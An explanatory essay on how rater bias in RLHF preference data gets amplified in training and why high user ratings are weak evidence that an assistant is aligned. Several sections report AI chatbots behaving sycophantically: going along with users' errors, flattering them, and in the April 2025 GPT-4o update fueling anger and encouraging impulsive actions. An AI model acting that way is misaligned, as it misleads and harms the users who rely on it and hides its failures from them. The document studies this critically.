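Training can turn a small shared preference into a large one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift in raters' condition that raises a response's share of the vote from 50% to 53%. The reward model would score that response 0.12 higher than the alternative. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two responses equally often, the trained assistant will give the favored one 77% of the time.

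Ferrara and colleagues demonstrated this amplification with planted biases. They added a signature with a first name to each response in a dataset and simulated 60 annotators, who on average favored names associated with women. A typical annotator would choose the favored name in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The starting models used such names about half the time, but after ordinary DPO this rose to 96% to 97%.

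The effect also appears with real annotators. After DPO on MultiPref, a small model's answers were 96 tokens (words or parts of words) longer on average, an increase of a third, and a larger model's answers were 68 tokens longer. Longer answers are sometimes better, so some of this increase may be an improvement.

The researchers corrected for the bias with a term like the one in Arena's style control, except that each annotator can have a separate coefficient. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by the planted biases and about half of the added length. As with style control, the user has to name the feature in advance. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't separate a bias that everyone shares from real quality. By default the method keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model, a choice that isn't derived from the data.

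Uneven compression creates the same problem. The developer can't tell from the votes whether raters care little about accuracy or fail to notice it, and so needs some evidence from outside the rater pool.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. An earlier length-control method, at its published setting, cut answers on MultiPref to 138 tokens but raised the share using formatting such as headings or bullet points from 58% before training to 70%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so discouraging one shifts optimization pressure to the others. It also cites work in which reducing the influence of length more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several such features to skews in the training data, using pairs of answers that differ mainly in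 one feature, such as a concise answer and a copy padded with redundant phrases.

### Asking how much better a response is

Developers sometimes ask raters whether a response is slightly or much better, because a simple choice between two responses doesn't show how large the lead is. Compression weakens these labels too. Suppose raters write "much better" when they perceive a lead of at least 0.5. If they register only a fifth of any difference in accuracy, they will perceive a response that is one unit more accurate as ahead by 0.2 and call it "slightly better". If they perceive a response that is 1.5 units better presented as ahead by 0.6, they will call it "much better". The more accurate response is actually ahead by 1.0 and the better-presented one by 0.6, so training a reward model with more weight on "much better" labels would make the imbalance worse.

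The problem is smaller if every rater is equally cautious about strong labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that its reward models' test scores hardly changed when the training ratings shifted systematically. A model can adapt to a consistent habit in using the scale, but it can't correct "slightly better" ratings based on accuracy that should often have been "much better".

### Measuring each rater's sensitivity

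Many datasets keep only one verdict per pair. MultiPref is unusual among public datasets because it keeps every label with an annotator identifier. This let Ferrara and colleagues estimate how far each simulated annotator leaned toward the planted features, and their estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95 or higher. But estimating one bias for the whole group produced nearly the same trained model. Separate labels helped identify unusual annotators but didn't help correct an error that all annotators shared. The researchers recommend treating the estimates as personal data because they describe individual workers.

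Sensitivity can be estimated in a similar way. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give all raters the same comparison and use the fact that

sensitivity × quality difference = ln(share choosing the better response / share choosing the worse one)

If experts choose the better response 80% of the time and novices 60%, the log-odds of choosing it are 1.39 for experts and 0.41 for novices. The quality difference is the same for both, so the novices' sensitivity is 0.29 times the experts'.

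This gives each rater a single sensitivity, which isn't enough when compression is uneven. Raters who perceive a fifth of any difference in accuracy but all of any difference in presentation would choose A over B 45% of the time, so their estimated sensitivity would be negative. To measure sensitivity to each quality separately, the researcher would need planted answers, as described earlier. If two answers differed by one unit in accuracy alone, these raters would choose correctly 55% of the time, and the researcher would need nearly 800 choices for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing. Estimating sensitivity to accuracy for a whole rater pool is therefore more realistic than estimating it for each person.

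Freedman and colleagues also point out an advantage of imperfect raters. If a rater always chooses the better response, their choices show which response is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes errs will err less often when the difference is large, so their error rate helps indicate its size. This holds only if raters want the same things and differ just in reliability, as the paper assumes.

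Wu tested whether raters' explanations are a useful check on their choices. Fifty crowdworkers chose between pairs of responses and then justified some of their choices. Four times for each worker, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. The workers noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details of the response they had rejected. The page showed only one response, so they may have forgotten which one they had chosen. Even so, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a good reason for the original choice.

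### Sending comparisons to experts

Expert labels are expensive, but they can be worth the price when novices barely notice the differences being rated. For small differences, the information in a choice grows with the square of the rater's sensitivity. If novices are a fifth as sensitive as experts to differences in accuracy, one expert choice about accuracy carries as much information as about 25 novice choices, so expert labels are the cheaper source unless they cost more than 25 times as much. Paying for experts gains nothing on presentation if novices are just as sensitive to it.

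Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested the value of choosing the right rater in two simulated control tasks. Four simulated teachers compared attempts at each task, and each teacher was reliable only in its own area. Having the most expert teacher judge each comparison, instead of a random teacher, raised the average score from 259 to 890 in a walking task and from 396 to 756 in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The five runs of the balancing task varied so much that its gain could be chance.

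Daniels-Koch and Freedman programmed the teachers, so they could give the method each teacher's exact level of expertise on every comparison. They acknowledge that nobody can observe expertise directly in people. A developer would have to rely on qualifications or tests with known answers.

The developer also has to decide which comparisons need an expert. Close comparisons are a natural choice because mistakes there seem to do the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small reward model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest margins instead. Reversing all of these close pairs is harsher than guessing, since people who guess still get about half of the close pairs right.

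Disagreement among novices can flag some difficult comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate, from features of the two responses, how likely a label is to be reversed. The paper uses these estimates to make training more robust, but they could also be used to select pairs for experts.

However, the most damaging comparisons may look easy. If nearly every novice picks the polished answer and misses its error, they will agree with each other and nobody will send the pair to an expert. Gao and colleagues got large gains by removing comparisons with uncertain labels, even when this left less than half the data. But they measured uncertainty with the same model that defined the right answers, which a real developer doesn't have. It would be sensible to also give experts a random sample of all comparisons, so that they can catch errors that most novices miss.

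### Gold sets and experts' tastes

A gold set is a collection of expert-labeled responses that developers use to check other raters or automated judges. It could provide the outside evidence that votes lack. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how their organization, Forum AI, builds one. Senior practitioners evaluate AI responses and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small team turns the explanations into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of responses. Engineers then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those labels about as well as the experts agree with each other.

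The first application was AI reporting of news. Two experts applying the standards agreed on whether responses were neutral with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. The AI judge matched the agreed expert labels with an F1 score of 0.86, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. On source quality, the calibrated judges did much better than AI models without the standards. This is useful because off-the-shelf judges lean slightly toward the crowd's verdicts.

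Forum AI has a stake in the result, since it produces such evaluations. High agreement can mislead here too, because experts who follow the same detailed standards should agree more often even if the standards are wrong. The work also took several hundred hours of interviews across several fields. An assistant used for every subject would need many such evaluations, and Forum AI already expects to replace about a third of its test prompts as fields change.

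One objection is that expert labels encode experts' tastes. When experts disagree for good reasons, Goldfarb and colleagues refer the question to a larger group and, if that fails, take a majority vote. In history or politics, this can turn one defensible interpretation into the correct label. The organization recruits panels with different professional and intellectual backgrounds to limit the problem, but a reward model trained on the final label would still not learn the minority's view.

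Experts may also undervalue things that other users need, just as the experts in the laptop study had little use for the explanations that novices valued. Suppose one answer is 0.2 units more accurate than another but one unit harder to follow. Users who give clarity a weight of 0.4 relative to accuracy are better off with the clearer answer by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Experts who can follow either answer easily might give clarity a weight of only 0.1 and prefer the more accurate answer by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Training on their choices would produce an assistant that suits experts.

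The objection is strongest against asking experts which response they prefer overall. It is weaker if experts judge only whether an answer is correct and safe, and the intended users judge whether they can understand and apply it. The developer then has to decide how much accuracy to trade for clarity, which neither group's judgments can settle. That decision will differ between a drug dose and a recipe.

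## From high ratings to claims of alignment

High ratings also serve as evidence that a trained assistant is aligned with its users. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Users rate the assistant as helpful.
2. Users can detect when it fails their goals.
3. So high ratings show that it serves their goals.
4. So it is aligned with them.

Lines 1 and 2 are factual premises, and lines 3 and 4 are inferences. The first premise is the easiest to establish, but an average covers only the people who gave a rating. Someone who gave up on the assistant after two bad answers may not be among them. Ratings also depend partly on what users were told to expect, as in the experiment with misleading model descriptions.

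### Three meanings of "aligned with its users"

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The tenant is angry and wants a fierce letter, and the goal is to get the money back. But the tenant doesn't know that the next landlord will ask this one for a reference. The assistant could be aligned with the tenant in three senses:

| The assistant | In the tenant's case | What a novice's high rating supports |
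|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the user's present preferences | The letter is as fierce as the tenant wanted | Good evidence, because the rating expresses the preference |
| Advances the user's goals | The landlord returns the deposit | Some evidence, if the user has seen the result and can judge the assistant's part in it |
| Serves the user's interests as they would judge them if informed | The tenant would still want this letter after learning about the reference | Little evidence, because the user lacks the relevant information |

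*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make the last meaning more precise. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are lasting principles, not passing preferences. An assistant doesn't disempower people just by changing what they do or letting a skill lapse. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is not disempowered. The tenant lacks a fact, and under this definition, the tenant still decides how much the reference is worth.

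### What approval is worth when users miss failures

Approval is evidence of success only if users would have withheld it after a failure. Suppose an assistant achieves the user's goal in 60% of tasks, and users approve of its work in 90% of those. The value of their approval then depends on how many failures they also approve of:

| Share of failures that users approve of | Overall approval | Successes among approved tasks |
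|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 93% |
| 70% | 82% | 66% |

Users who notice less approve of the same assistant more often, but their approval is weaker evidence of success. In the second row, learning that a user approved raises the chance of success only from 60% to 66%.

An assistant can also affect how many of its failures users overlook. A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with users or flatter them when a correction would serve them better. When it agrees with a user's mistaken idea, the user has one less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

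Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student debugged two faulty models, one with a chatbot that went along with mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the model's score with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was not significantly different from zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and only seven students described a difference related to sycophancy.

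The students did notice some of the difference in results. They could display their model's scores at any time, and they rated their own improvement significantly higher with the correcting chatbot. But many of them missed the chatbot's part in it. One student blamed a poor result with the agreeable chatbot on having asked uninformed questions. Another didn't believe the correcting chatbot's accurate diagnosis and then gave the chatbot a low reliability rating. To detect that an assistant has failed them, users have to notice that the task went badly and work out that the assistant contributed.

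The similar ratings are weaker evidence than the difference in results. A study of 24 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The difference in results was about 0.7 standard deviations, based on the published test statistic, so the study could easily have missed a somewhat smaller difference in perceived helpfulness.

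### Regret and what ratings record

Users of commercial chatbots also approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifiers identified conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of persecution or writing all of a user's romantic messages. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

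The classifiers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when the distortion affected users' value judgments or actions, and users in those conversations often expressed regret. We would expect this pattern if users lower their ratings only for harm they recognize. Someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory thinks they have learned something, but the reply to a scripted message may show the sender that it was a mistake.

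However, the low ratings partly result from the method. The classifiers could find a distorted action only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and people who come back to complain are likely to leave a thumbs-down. Someone who regretted the message a week later may have left a thumbs-up. There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a different response.

In a separate sample of conversations, some users asked for a message, got what they asked for and sent it, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The assistant had advanced their immediate goal, but they didn't recognize the result as their own. These cases also count against inferring that an assistant is aligned with users because it advances their goals.

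Inferring alignment from high ratings also extends a claim about rated conversations to everything else the assistant does. In a 2026 analysis quoted by Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An assistant could therefore have a high average rating across all topics while regularly flattering people who ask about spirituality.

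### Equal ratings, unequal assistants

A more modest conclusion is that two assistants with the same ratings are equally aligned. Some of the objections above don't apply to it, because if users overrate both assistants by the same amount, the excess cancels out. But compression is a bigger problem for this conclusion, because it can result in the same ratings for assistants that differ in alignment.

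Suppose assistant A succeeds in 80% of tasks and B in 60%, and users again approve of 90% of successes. If they approve of 10% of failures, approval is 74% for A and 58% for B. If they approve of 70% of failures, approval is 86% for A and 82% for B, so a 20-point difference in success becomes a 4-point difference in approval. If B is more flattering and users approve of 85% of its failures, its approval rises to 88%, above A's 86%.

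In a recent experiment, assistants that behaved very differently received very similar ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy above agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

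Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. The standard and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly in ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust. Based on the published estimates, their ratings differed by about 0.03 points for respect and 0.12 for satisfaction on a 5-point scale, although their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 percentage points. The accuracy-first version scored lowest, with 3.76 for satisfaction compared with 4.41 for the standard version.

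The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants had little opportunity to see a version abandon one. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have reasonably disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed with them. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people preferred the less accurate assistant, but it does show that an assistant's reliability under pressure can vary greatly without affecting its ratings in ordinary conversation. Similarly, the crowdworkers in the study by Chi and colleagues found the friend and therapist replies equally helpful.

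### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update largely because users liked it, then withdrew it within days. The company described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Before release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like the new version.

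Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The company chose to rely on the favorable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the new model on April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call".

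The episode is a clear counterexample to inferring alignment from high ratings, at least by OpenAI's own standards. It doesn't show that users can't detect sycophancy, because user feedback helped alert OpenAI over the weekend, and the wider public may have noticed what the small test had missed. It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy came from training on ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

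The expert testers sensed a problem but couldn't name it, so their objection was easy to overrule. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user data look good.

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but that may not be enough. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), people discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its conversations as more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood by it. But they were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), which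 a developer who tracked only satisfaction with the chatbot would have missed. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance only as exploratory.

### The case for trusting users

A defender of user ratings can reply that appealing to users' informed interests is paternalistic, because users are the authority on their own goals. Only the tenant knows whether they want the money, an apology or just to be rid of the landlord. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that people must discover their own values, and that an assistant risks disempowering users when it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even with good intentions. A panel of experts who decide what users ought to appreciate could disempower millions of people at once in the same way.

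Experts may also overlook things that users need, as the laptop study suggests, or value things that users don't need. For example, a housing lawyer may mark a letter down for omitting a statute that no landlord would look up.

Clarity and comfort are also part of help. Someone who writes to a chatbot at midnight about a quarrel may want to feel less alone more than they want an analysis.

The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues are the best evidence for this defense. In one of them, people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths than other people rated a neutral one, but not significantly higher for practical advice. They could apparently tell comfort from information, and didn't rate the advice higher just because they had enjoyed the comfort. In another, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing how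 they differed, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The three chatbots had identical instructions on tone, so unlike in the experiment by Naveed and Fain, agreement itself probably made the difference.

The more pleasant assistant may also help users just as much. When Naveed and Fain had 198 other people revise emails with feedback from one of the four versions, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. The estimated differences were under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5, with margins of error of about 0.15. If that holds for other tasks, it is sensible to choose the version that feels more respectful.

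### Where facts can settle the dispute

People can decide their own goals and still be wrong about what helps them reach those goals. The machine-learning students wanted a better model, and the agreeable chatbot didn't help them get one. That judgment doesn't depend on an expert's taste, because it is based on the students' own goal and a score they could see for themselves.

If comfort counts as part of help, that is also a reason to ask raters about it separately, because a helpfulness score of 4 could mean sound advice, kind words or some of each. The two chatbots in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues may have given equally good practical advice, or people with the sycophantic one may not have noticed that its advice was worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality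 and placed more trust in the model's competence and integrity. In that study, agreement seemed to improve people's opinion of more than the chatbot's warmth.

The preference for the sycophantic chatbot wasn't informed enough to support the defense. The 500 people chose after short conversations, and nobody told them that three weeks with such a chatbot might leave them less satisfied with their friends. Researchers could repeat the experiment and tell half the participants about that result before they choose. If that half still chose the sycophantic chatbot about as often as the other half, the defense would be much stronger.

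Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose sycophantic chatbots reliably comfort people and make their social lives a fifth of a point less satisfying. A person with a large family and a person with nobody to call could weigh these effects differently without either making a mistake. Whether a company should offer such a chatbot by default is also partly a question of values. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that a single default can't suit all of its users, then about 500 million a week.

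Alignment is hardest to assess when the assistant has changed the judgment that a user would rely on to evaluate it. If a chatbot convinces someone of a conspiracy theory, that person may be delighted with the chatbot and feel no regret. The chatbot is aligned with this person if alignment means satisfying their present preferences, but not if it means serving their informed interests. Evidence can show that the theory is false, but it can't determine which definition of alignment to use.

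### Assistance games

A different approach to training avoids treating approval as the thing to maximize. In an assistance game, the user and the assistant act in a shared environment and get the same reward, but only the user knows what the reward depends on. *AssistanceZero* traces the idea to work from 2014 and 2016 that used the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The assistant tries to maximize

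expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) × R(state, user's action, assistant's action; θ)

The sum covers every step t of the interaction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. R is the reward at each step, and θ is the user's goal, which the assistant can't observe and has to infer from what the user does.

In RLHF, a thumbs-up adds to the data that define the reward. In an assistance game, it is only evidence about θ, so the assistant gains nothing by flattering the user into giving one. The assistant also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the tenant caring only about the money and a 40% probability to the reference mattering more. If a fierce letter is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, sending it has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If asking takes time worth 0.1 and leads to the right letter, worth 1, it has an expected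 value of 0.9.

This depends on an accurate model of how people behave. In the earlier example, if the assistant assumes that users approve of only 10% of failures, it will take an approval to mean a 93% chance of success. If users actually approve of 70% of failures, the chance is only 66%. Novices are no better at noticing errors in an assistance game, so the designer has to include their limited sensitivity in the model.

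The goal also has to be measurable during training. In Minecraft, θ is a complete plan of the house, so a computer can add a point for each correct block and subtract one for each mistake. For programming, *AssistanceZero* suggests a set of tests that the finished code should pass. Nobody has an equivalent for advice about a marriage, and a developer who substitutes users' ratings brings back the original problem.

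Even with a perfect measure of the goal, an assistant still has to learn to act when it is unsure what the user wants. The Minecraft assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. The assistant that planned under uncertainty built 27% of the house in the same simulation.

The theory also doesn't define what "aligned" should mean. The designer has to choose whether θ represents a passing wish, a practical goal or an informed interest. In the standard form, θ is fixed from the start, but people often work out what they want while talking to the assistant, and the assistant may influence what they decide.

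### Evidence for a sound claim

A developer who claims that an assistant is aligned with its users should specify whether this means their present preferences or their goals, because each claim needs different evidence. Ratings are enough for a claim about present preferences, especially if users rate comfort, clarity and advice separately. A claim about goals also needs an outcome measure, such as whether the code ran or the user got a deposit back, and a comparison with people who used another assistant or none.

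Neither source is likely to reveal a harm that users don't notice and the outcome measure doesn't cover. To find such harms, experts need to check for specific behaviors, such as stating guesses as facts or giving up a correct answer under pressure. The unease of OpenAI's testers shows why asking "does this seem good to you?" is too vague. Chi and colleagues recommend a similar combination of user ratings and expert-informed checks, which language models apply to large numbers of conversations. Evaluators should break the results down by topic, since an overall rate of 9% can conceal a rate of 38% on one topic.

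Informed interests are the hardest to document. One practical method is to tell users what the outcomes and the expert review showed, then ask whether they would still choose the assistant. Sharma and colleagues also recommend interviewing users and following them over several sessions, which could capture regret that only appears later.

The claim should also specify how the developer recruited the raters, what they knew about the task, whether they rated help with their own problems, and how well they could tell answers with planted errors from correct ones.

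A good report on the deposit letters might look like this, with invented numbers. Of 400 tenants without legal training who used the assistant in a real dispute, 85% rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Within two months, 62% had recovered their deposit, compared with 50% of 400 tenants whom the researchers had randomly assigned to write their own letters. The difference was 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19). Housing lawyers found a false statement of law in 8% of the letters. After learning this, 70% of the tenants said they would use the assistant again.

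This would be good evidence that the assistant advances one goal of one group of users, and some evidence that most of them would endorse its help once informed. Suppose 400 similar tenants, also assigned at random, used a second assistant, and 85% also rated it 4 or 5, but only 52% recovered their deposits. The second assistant would be worse at getting tenants their money back, despite having equal ratings.
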